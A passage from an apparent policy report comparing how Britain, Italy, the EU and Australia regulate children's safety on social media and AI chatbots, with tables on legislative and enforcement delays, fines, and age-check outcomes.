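| First proposals to white paper | October 2017 to April 2019 | 1.5 |
| White paper to draft bill | April 2019 to May 2021 | 2.1 |
| Draft bill to final bill | May 2021 to March 2022 | 0.8 |
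| Final bill to Act | March 2022 to October 2023 | 1.6 |
| Act to illegal content duties | October 2023 to March 2025 | 1.4 |

The first five rows make up the 19.7-year legislative lag. The last row is the commencement lag, which was 1.7 years for the duties to protect children from legal but harmful content. More than two-thirds of the legislative lag had passed before the government proposed anything.

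Politics slowed the legislation over the next six years. Britain had four prime ministers between the white paper and the Act. The Commons broke off its debate on the bill in July 2022, after Boris Johnson resigned, and did not resume until December. The bill would have made the largest platforms say how they dealt with content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics, including one of the candidates to succeed Johnson, expected this to suppress lawful opinions, so the government removed those duties in November 2022 but kept the ones that protect children.

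Ofcom's consultations account for most of the commencement lag. The regulator published draft codes on illegal content two weeks after the Act passed and final ones 13 months later. Companies then had three months to assess their risks before the duties applied. Other duties, such as those on fraudulent advertising, do not yet apply. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027, which would make the longest commencement lag about 3.7 years.

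### How the duties work

The Act applies to services where users can share content with each other, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. More than 100,000 services are in scope, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet*. For most of them, the process works as follows:

1. The provider assesses the risk of users encountering illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it also assesses the risk from legal content that could harm them, such as posts promoting eating disorders.
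2. The provider takes proportionate steps to reduce those risks. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific measures, and the law treats a provider that adopts them as complying. Providers can choose other measures if they can justify them.
3. A service that allows pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance. Asking users to confirm that they are over 18 is not enough.
4. If Ofcom suspects a breach, it investigates and issues a provisional decision. The provider can respond before Ofcom makes a final one.

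Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If all of Meta's 2025 revenue qualified, its maximum fine would be about $20 billion, more than its settlement with the American states. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut off a site.

Jeremy Wright, who published the white paper as culture secretary, had considered a list of dos and don'ts instead of a duty of care. He told a House of Lords hearing in November 2026 that he rejected the list because it would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Lorna Woods, a law professor who had helped persuade him, told the same hearing that Ofcom had used the flexibility of a duty of care less than she expected. Its codes concentrate on takedown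 systems and age checks, both of which the Act specifically mentions. Damian Collins, a former minister for the bill, objected that Ofcom denies that platforms must proactively look for illegal content, which he thinks the Act plainly requires.

Companies that follow Ofcom's codes receive legal protection, which gives them certainty but leaves them little legal reason to do more than Ofcom recommends.

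### Who Ofcom has fined

By early 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into 96 sites run by 30 companies, according to *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, a report by Hoddinott and Storey for the radio station LBC. The latest figures for fines are in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to the Lords committee from Ofcom's head of online safety, dated 6 October 2026. It reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total.

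The table shows some of the larger fines and the one Ofcom is known to have collected. It draws on LBC's report, Inforrm's *Age checks* and Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026).

| Provider | Service | Fines | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8579 LLC | Pornography sites | £1.4 million | One site still lacked adequate age checks at the time of the decision |
| AVS Group | 18 pornography sites | £1.05 million | Added age checks but had not paid by early 2026 |
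| Not named | Suicide forum | £950,000 | Restricted British access inconsistently |
| Kick Online Entertainment | Pornography site | £830,000 | Added age checks before the final decision |
| Youngtek Solutions | Pornography | £600,000 | Added age checks |
| Itai Tech | Nudification site | £55,000 | Paid and blocked British users |

Griffiths didn't name the two providers that had paid. Subtracting Itai Tech's £55,000 from the total paid leaves £80,000. Ofcom fined First Time Videos, another pornography company, exactly that amount, so it was probably the second provider. Pornography companies account for at least £4.7 million of the fines, including £730,000 that Ofcom imposed on one provider in September 2026.

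Most of the companies are overseas. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counts nine fined companies that were based abroad or did not state their location, whose penalties totalled £6.1 million by the end of June. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the owners or their assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Griffiths said some companies had tried to avoid enforcement by incorporating in places whose company registers give little information.

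The cases against larger companies have taken longer. Ofcom opened an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints but kept it open, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom also began investigating the messaging service Telegram in the spring and Aylo, which runs Pornhub, in September.

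None of the known fines was against a major social media company. By the date of Griffiths' letter, the enforcement lag for social media under this Act was therefore at least 1.6 years, counted from March 2025, when the illegal content duties began, and the regulatory lag was at least 22.7 years. Ofcom fined smaller providers sooner. It issued its first fine seven months after the duties began, in October 2025, fining the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring information requests.

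### Compliance without payment

Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that the regulator looks at the changes companies make and does not "measure success through fines".

There is decent evidence that the Act has changed how services behave. By December 2025, more than half of the 100 most popular adult services in Britain had introduced age assurance, as had X, Reddit and Discord, according to Ofcom (2025). AVS added proper age checks although it hadn't paid its fine, and Kick added them after a provisional decision, before any fine was imposed. Ofcom has also secured changes without a formal case. When it reviewed 104 risk assessments and told 11 providers to do more work, all 11 sent revised records or further information. After it wrote to the largest platforms in 2026, Snap, Meta and Roblox agreed to new measures against grooming.

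This shows that pressure from Ofcom changes what companies do, but it doesn't show that unpaid fines are harmless. An overseas site that expects never to pay can ignore the rules until Ofcom investigates, then add age checks and keep what it earned in the meantime. Two sites in the 8579 case seem to have changed owners during the investigation, and Ofcom made no findings on them.

Griffiths' letter suggests that Ofcom sees the problem. Ofcom can't currently ask a court to cut off a site just for not paying a fine, and Griffiths suggested changing this. He also suggested court orders that would cover copies of a blocked site without a new hearing, and a power to require urgent action without going to court.

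The chair of the Lords committee noted that an Ofcom report had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. Wright suggested that the harms might be multiplying, in which case no change could be a kind of success. That may be true, but testing it would require an estimate of what children would have seen without the Act. In research that Ofcom published in December 2025, 58% of parents surveyed thought the measures in its codes were already making children safer, though only 36% had noticed a possible effect on their own child's online activity.

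### Two chatbots with the same risk

Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. Suppose two companies build companion chatbots on the same model, and both chatbots sometimes encourage suicidal users to kill themselves. The first company lets users post their conversations to a shared feed, so it has to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce that risk and answer to Ofcom. The second company offers only private conversations and has none of these duties, although a child using its chatbot alone may be in just as much danger.

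Adding or removing a feature can change whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot. The table applies the tests in Ofcom's guidance (2026) to versions of the same chatbot.

| Version | Position under the Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private chat, no web search, no pornography | Not covered |
| Searches multiple websites | Covered for material it finds by searching |
| Lets users share content with each other | Covered for shared content |
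| Generates pornographic images | Must check ages for that content |

Even when a chatbot can search the web, the Act generally doesn't cover images it creates without searching, unless they are pornographic or users can share them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) says that the rule on pornography covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't cover the sexual role-play in text that many companion chatbots offer.

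Wright's duty of care was meant to outlast changes in technology. It is flexible about harms and how companies should reduce them, but it applies only to a fixed list of service types, which was out of date before the duties took effect.

The government was slow to accept that the Act had a gap. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* reports that, in a Commons debate in November 2025, the chair of the science and technology committee said ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI. On 10 December, the minister for AI and online safety was still asking MPs to point out any gaps (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). Ofcom published its list of uncovered chatbots eight days later. The Grok case then exposed the problem, because Ofcom could investigate X but not the separate Grok app's creation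 of illegal images.

### A power to extend the Act

On 16 February 2026, the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). To do this, the government amended the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to let ministers change the Online Safety Act through regulations. The bill became law in April.

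This method saved time but reduced scrutiny. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but can't normally amend them. The law firm CMS described the proposed powers as broad, and a future minister could use them in ways Parliament did not expect. Without them, however, ministers would need a new act for every product that didn't fit the 2023 definitions.

The government then took more than seven months after the bill became law to open a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

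Ministers have already decided to close the gap, and the consultation is about how to do it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that they propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. It could include image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their services producing illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as other services. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds that ministers are considering targeted exemptions.

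The April law created a power to regulate chatbot companies but placed no duties on them, so the legislative lag for standalone chatbots has not ended. It is already just over four years, counted from ChatGPT's launch. If the regulations pass in mid-2027 and the duties take as long to start as they did after the 2023 Act, the duties will apply from late 2028. Ofcom may be quicker this time because it can adapt its existing codes.

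### Legal but harmful content

The proposed duties cover only illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the second chatbot in the example would have to guard against it. Advice on hiding an eating disorder from one's parents is usually legal. The Act's child safety duties cover such advice on services already in scope, but the new regulations would not extend those duties to standalone chatbots like the second one.

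The government plans to deal with some other risks separately, using powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Under-18s would lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots would be barred from offering them sexual role-play, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). This would close the gap for explicit text. Chatbots would also have to impose breaks on users under 18, as MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reported. None of these measures would stop a chatbot from giving a 14-year-old dangerous dieting advice.

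Under the same powers, the government will ban social media companies from serving under-16s. It has named Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X, but doesn't intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would put the first regulations to Parliament by the end of 2026 so that the ban could start in spring 2027, with more regulations to follow by July 2027. A 15-year-old could then switch from Instagram to a chatbot, as with Meta's settlement, possibly before the new illegal content duties apply.

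Ministers also want phones and tablets to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. In June they gave the industry three months to produce plans. Apple and Google offered changes, but the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons that these did not go far enough and promised a new law, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. She added that the government would reconsider the law if companies solved the problem first.

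## Europe's emergency orders on chatbots and its Digital Services Act cases

In March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not need a new law because the GDPR already covered chatbots. The EU's newer Digital Services Act is meant partly to protect children on large platforms. It had applied in full for more than two years before the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached even a provisional view that Meta was breaking the Act's rules on protecting children.

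### The Replika and ChatGPT orders

Replika is a companion chatbot from Luka, a San Francisco company, that users can set up as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. Journalists who tested it reported that it had no filter for children and gave them wholly unsuitable replies. In its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that new users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, and that the app did not block those who said they were under age. On 2 February, the Garante's president ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The order covered adults too, partly because Luka had no age checks.

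Children were less central to the ChatGPT order of 30 March. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT's statements about people could be wrong, and OpenAI did not check users' ages although its terms barred under-13s. The Garante might well have issued the order without the age-check ground.

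Both orders used the same emergency procedure:

1. The GDPR lets a data protection authority temporarily limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer without processing what users type, so a ban on processing shuts it down.
2. If a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting of the Garante's four-member board, the president can sign the order alone.
3. The order takes effect when the company receives it. The company has 20 days to report what it has done, and can challenge the order in court.
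4. The board must ratify the order at its next meeting, within 30 days, or the order loses its effect from the start. The board ratified the ChatGPT order on 8 April.

OpenAI was a major provider and the order was binding, so the regulatory lag for ChatGPT in Italy was four months, all of it enforcement lag. Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023) dates Replika's launch to 2017, so the delay for Replika was between five and six years. The Garante had the same law and emergency power for nearly all of that time. It acted on both chatbots soon after they made the news, so it moved quickly on ChatGPT partly because ChatGPT was famous.

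### What OpenAI and Luka changed

OpenAI blocked Italian users and asked for talks. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, most of them about privacy notices and people's rights over their data (Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023)). One condition was an age gate based on the age users entered. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April (Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (2023)).

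The new age gate blocked anyone who gave an age under 13. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed, but OpenAI did not check. The Garante had also asked for a plan to start verifying users' ages by the end of September. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI then said it would use Yoti, a British age-check company, which would examine identity documents or estimate age from a selfie. The selfie estimates were wrong by 1.79 years on average, so many 12-year-olds could probably pass as 13, which takes an error of only one year.

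Luka blocked Italian users as well. It added an age gate for over-18s and a 24-hour wait to stop rejected children from immediately trying another birth date. It also limited sexual conversations to people who were already using the app on 1 February 2023. The Garante agreed in June to suspend the order on six conditions.

Nearly two years later, the Garante found in technical checks that these measures were easy to get around, as its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records. A rejected child could open a private browser window and register with a different email address, even an invented one. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their true birth date in their profile and keep using the app. Luka had also promised software to spot children from what they wrote, but the app asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18.

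### The fines and the Rome judgment

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 2 February 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| Conditional suspension | 22 June 2023 | 11 April 2023 |
| Fine | €5 million, April 2025 | €15 million, November 2024 |
| Appeal | Luka appealed; no known ruling | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 |

The Garante fined Luka partly because the company had no age checks when the regulator issued its 2023 order. The Garante noted in its press release on the fine that an appeal was pending. It also fined OpenAI over five breaches, including the lack of age checks, and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign.

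The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole OpenAI decision without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The judge held that because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should then have passed the case to Ireland.

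The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024, and had sent Ireland only those it considered ongoing. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Under it, a court would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew which authority could investigate, and two authorities might split one case.

This is a reasonable argument for a clear rule, but the rule may leave no authority able to punish the early breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary published by the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish base. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU base, which a dozen European authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an office in one EU country before any authority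 reached a decision.

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that none had published a final decision on the launch period. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the court announced its ruling.

### Irish fines on Instagram and TikTok

Most large technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission usually leads cases about children's data. It fined Instagram €405 million in September 2022 for making children's accounts public by default and displaying the phone numbers and email addresses of children with business accounts. In September 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's accounts public by default in 2020. The Instagram fine came 4.3 years after the GDPR's duties began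 in May 2018, and the TikTok fine 5.3 years after. In both cases other national authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision, and a board of all the EU's data protection authorities had to settle the dispute.

Italy had acted on TikTok sooner. An exception to the one-stop shop lets any national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. The Garante used it in January 2021, after the death of a ten-year-old girl that news reports linked to a TikTok challenge. It ordered TikTok to stop processing the data of users whose age TikTok could not establish. TikTok asked all its Italian users for their birth dates again and removed more than 500,000 accounts that probably belonged to children under 13. If that order marks the end of the regulatory lag for social media in Italy, the lag lasted 17 years from Facebook's launch, including an enforcement lag of 2.7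 years.

### The Digital Services Act's slow start

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that children can use to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children's privacy, safety and security, and bans showing them ads based on profiling. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children. The Commission supervises these largest platforms itself. The table shows how long each stage took.

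| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's launch to the Commission's proposal | February 2004 to December 2020 | 16.9 |
| Proposal to enactment | December 2020 to October 2022 | 1.8 |
| Enactment to duties on the largest platforms | October 2022 to August 2023 | 0.8 |
| Duties to the opening of the Meta case | August 2023 to May 2024 | 0.7 |
| Opening of the case to first preliminary finding on children | May 2024 to April 2026 | 2.0 |

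The EU passed its law within two years of proposing it, while Britain took six. The duties applied to the largest platforms first and to all others from February 2024. But the Commission did not publish its guidelines on protecting children until July 2025, almost two years after the largest platforms' duties began. The guidelines recommend, for example, making accounts private by default and switching off autoplay and other features that encourage excessive use. Britain did similar work during the commencement lag, whereas the EU did it during the enforcement lag.

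The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission relied on them in its preliminary findings on Meta of 29 April 2026 (Bellissens, *The European Commission has reached the preliminary conclusion*, 2026). Meta's terms bar children under 13 from Instagram and Facebook. The Commission found that Meta's measures to enforce this did not seem effective, and that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of younger children getting in (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). In March, the Commission reached similar findings on Pornhub and three other pornography sites, which let in anyone who clicked to say they were over 18 (The Next Web, *Meta found in breach of EU law*).

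On 10 July the Commission also made preliminary findings about addictive design. It found that Meta had not adequately assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations might do to users' physical and mental wellbeing (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). In August, the judge in New Mexico's case against Meta declined to restrict most of these features.

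Before the Commission can rule that a company broke the law, it has to set out its case in a preliminary finding. The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of ruling on the breach. The Commission has no deadline for a final decision. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, roughly what it has guaranteed to pay the American states.

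As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any platform over child protection. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, such as keeping advertising records and giving researchers access to data.

The Commission has made one binding decision that bears on children, and it did so quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission feared that it would be addictive, especially for children, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August the Commission made the withdrawal permanent and binding. So the Digital Services Act can also produce quick results. But TikTok could give up its new rewards more easily than Meta could give up its recommendations, which are central to Meta's business.

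### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The Digital Services Act's child-protection duties apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they generally don't cover a chatbot that only answers one person in private. As in Britain, whether the law applies depends partly on a chatbot's features. If a very large platform builds a chatbot into its app, it must consider the chatbot when assessing risks to children. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that about 120 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature each month, well above the threshold of 45 million for the strictest duties. Those duties apply only once the Commission designates a service, and it is debatable how far they would cover replies that ChatGPT writes without searching.

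The AI Act covers chatbots whether or not they share or search for anything, but few of its duties are specifically about children:

- Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
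- AI used to decide school admissions, mark students' work or watch for cheating counts as high-risk. Its developers will have to consider whether it could harm under-18s, but not until December 2027.
- A ban on nudification apps, which Parliament and national governments added in 2026, began to apply in December.

The first of these could cover a companion chatbot that uses a lonely 13-year-old's attachment to keep them talking. But a regulator would have to prove that the chatbot distorted the child's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. That is much harder than proving that Luka never asked for a birth date. The AI Act has no general requirement for chatbots to check ages, and it does not treat companion chatbots as high-risk just because children use them.

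### Speed and its limits

The Garante could act on chatbots in weeks because it needed to show little more than an obvious failing, such as a registration page that didn't ask for an age. A company can also formally correct such a failing quickly without keeping children out. OpenAI restored its service 29 days after the order with an age check that a child could pass by entering a different birth year, as on many American sites under COPPA.

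When the Garante found that Replika's age checks still didn't work, it could have blocked the app again with another emergency order, but it gave Luka 30 days to fix them instead. It would have had more leverage if it had required the checks to pass a test before Italian users returned. Meta's American settlement includes a similar requirement, a limit on how many teenagers may pass as adults.

Still, Luka had no age checks before the order. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI would not have made its changes voluntarily. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI did make them within a month, and the court in Rome did not undo them when it annulled the fine. OpenAI also offered the new privacy information outside Italy, to users across Europe and in some cases beyond, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

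Emergency orders are also blunt. Every adult in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, although three of the order's four grounds did not concern children. Data protection law also gives an authority little power over what a chatbot tells a child whose parents have agreed to its use. Meta's recommendations are even harder to regulate, because the Commission has to show how they affect people and then defend its remedy in court. A two-year investigation is easier to justify for that work than for establishing that children under 13 use Instagram.

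OpenAI's Irish base would weaken another Italian order, because the urgent exception would limit it to three months. After that, much would depend on Ireland, which has acted quickly before. In August 2024, its data protection authority asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training the Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and the following month X agreed to stop permanently.

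## Australia's online safety regulator and its codes

Australia's online safety codes, unlike Italy's emergency orders, govern what a chatbot may tell a child. Their binding rules on sexual and self-harm content have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. Parliament didn't have to pass a chatbot law first because the eSafety Commissioner, a specialist regulator, could already extend rules to almost any online service.

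### How a code becomes binding

Parliament created the office, usually called eSafety, in 2015. At first its main job was to get social media companies to take down posts that bullied Australian children. The Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, gave it much wider powers, including one to make statutory codes. The process works as follows:

1. The commissioner asks industry associations to draft a code for one part of the industry, such as app stores, and one class of harmful material.
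2. The associations write a draft and consult the public.
3. The commissioner registers the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it doesn't, she can write a binding standard herself, as eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) explains.
4. The duties begin after a notice period, which has been six months for every code so far.
5. If a company breaks a code, the commissioner can direct it to comply. A company that ignores the direction risks a court-ordered penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

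In 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, rejected the industry's draft codes on illegal material for two groups of services, and in 2024 she replaced them with her own standards. Enforcement is more lenient, because a company can break a code for months without paying a penalty as long as it complies once eSafety tells it to.

### The codes reach companion chatbots

In July 2024 Inman Grant asked for a second set of codes, on pornography, self-harm and other material unsuitable for children. The drafts were due on 19 December, but she granted several extensions, partly so the industry could account for the new age limit for social media. In April 2025, according to eSafety, she told the associations that none of their drafts was good enough and gave them until 20 May to fix them. She also objected that the rules on companion chatbots did not cover chatbots within social media and messaging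 services.

The eSafety Commissioner registered three codes in June 2025 and the other six, which include the rules for chatbots, on 9 September (Baker McKenzie's *Australia Phase 2 online safety codes registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025)). A chatbot provider must now either prevent its service from generating sexually explicit material or check users' ages. It must also offer information about crisis and mental health services.

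Fourteen months passed between the request and the September registration. Ofcom took 13 months to turn its draft codes on illegal content into final ones, so letting the industry write the rules did not obviously save time. Australia saved time because it didn't need new legislation. Its 2021 Act has a category, "designated internet services", for most websites and apps that don't fit its other categories. Australia's codes would cover both of the British companion chatbots that posed the same risk, including any explicit role-play in text.

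### What four companion companies changed

On 16 October 2025, five months before the duties began, eSafety used a separate power under the Act to send legal notices to four AI companion providers. The notices required them to explain what they were doing to meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. Companies can't be fined for failing to meet those expectations, but they can be fined up to A$825,000 a day for refusing to answer a notice.

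eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025. None of the four had robust age checks, and three did not direct users to help when they wrote about self-harm. The table combines the companies' answers with a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children.

| Service | Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | Gap found | Change after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
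| Character.AI | 5% | Relied on users stating their age | Added age checks in Australia and removed open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | Did not check all its models' replies for harmful material | Limited chat to paying subscribers |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | No dedicated safety staff | Blocked Australian users |
| Nomi | 0.3% | No dedicated safety staff | Promised further age checks |

Character.AI's changes matter most because its 5% is about 125,000 children, compared with about 10,000 for Chub AI. But Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s worldwide in October 2025, while American families were suing it, so Australia probably deserves little credit for that. The Australian age checks look more like a response to the codes, because Character.AI introduced them in early 2026, shortly before the duties applied. Chai's subscription will keep out many children without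 a bank card, though it doesn't establish anyone's age.

These findings depend heavily on what the companies chose to tell eSafety. Inman Grant has since asked for powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently, arguing that company assurances can't show whether safeguards work (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

In the survey, 79% of children had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. More than half of the 79% had used the software for purposes that eSafety associates with companions, such as asking for personal advice or talking about their feelings. The codes also cover general assistants, but the notices went only to companion providers.

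Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, received none of the October notices. In November 2026, eight months after the duties began, journalists in Australia and Britain reported parents' accounts of Talkie's characters having sexual and abusive conversations with children. Apple removed the app worldwide after the journalists asked Apple for comment, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Days later, Talkie blocked web users in both countries (Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026)).

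eSafety had taken its first action under the new codes on 19 May, when it directed a nudification service to check ages. By 20 November, eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* named no companion provider, although it withheld the names of some services.

### A minimum age of 16

The age limit for social media came from a separate law. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and Parliament passed it eight days later with the support of both main parties. A Senate committee gave the public about a day to comment. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Platforms can't accept only government identity documents as proof of age. Children and parents face no penalties.

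McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, lists ten platforms that the age limit covers: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Reddit, Kick, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube and Twitch. Standalone chatbots fall outside it because the law applies to services that let users interact with each other and post material. A 15-year-old who loses a Snapchat account also loses Snapchat's My AI, but can still use ChatGPT. A companion app with a large enough community feed might qualify as social media.

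The table gives the lags in years up to early December 2026, counted from the launch of Character.AI in September 2022 and of Facebook in February 2004.

| | Companion chatbots | Social media age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative lag | 3.0 | 20.8 |
| Commencement lag | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Enforcement lag so far | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Regulatory lag so far | 4.2 | 22.8 |

In the first column, enactment means the code's registration, because the 2021 Act itself set no rules for chatbots' replies. If the Act's passage is used instead, the legislative lag is zero and the commencement lag is 3.5 years, but the total stays the same. Counting from Replika's launch in 2017 would add about five years.

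eSafety fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for not properly answering questions about child abuse material. That does not end the lag for social media, because X isn't one of the main services Australian children use.

### Fewer accounts, similar use

The government says platforms had removed more than five million accounts belonging to under-16s by June 2026 (AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). eSafety puts the number of Australians aged 10 to 17 at about 2.5 million, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use.

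In eSafety's evaluation, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before or around the start date to 42.1% in March and April 2026. Yet 81.5% of the 803 children in the follow-up had used one of the platforms in the past four weeks (EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026)). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reported that most of these children used social media as often as before and that their parents knew less about it.

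Both percentages can be true because the law restricts accounts, not viewing. At least 39% of the children used a platform without reporting an account of their own. Some were probably watching YouTube without logging in, which is legal, and others may have used someone else's account.

Surveys by private companies also suggest a modest effect. The parental-control company Qustodio found that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point. A survey by the research company Pureprofile found 78% of under-16s still on social media (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)). Only 31% had ever had a face scan to check their age, and nearly half of those said they could pass as over 16. So perhaps 15% of the children had passed a scan as over 16, while 69% had never had one. Weak enforcement by platforms seems a bigger problem than evasion by children.

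*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety's evaluation found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. The common fear that children barred from social media would turn to chatbots has therefore not come true so far. But if most children never left social media, the survey can't show what they would do under a limit that worked.

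### No fines yet, and a High Court challenge

eSafety opened investigations of the platforms in March 2026. In June the government said it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let the commissioner demand more evidence from companies. By October she was using the new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, but had not filed it. No platform appears to have paid a penalty for breaking the age limit.

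The platforms say they are complying. Meta had removed more than 750,000 accounts by August. It wants operating systems or app stores to supply one reliable signal of a user's age, which would make checks more consistent across apps and move much of the responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google.

The High Court heard two challenges to the law on 3 and 4 November, from Reddit and from a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project. The court has found an implied freedom of political communication in Australia's constitution, which has no equivalent of the First Amendment. A law that burdens political debate is invalid if the burden is disproportionate to a legitimate purpose. Reddit's lawyer called the limit a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026)). The government defended it as a modest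 way to reduce harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### A clear line or safer products

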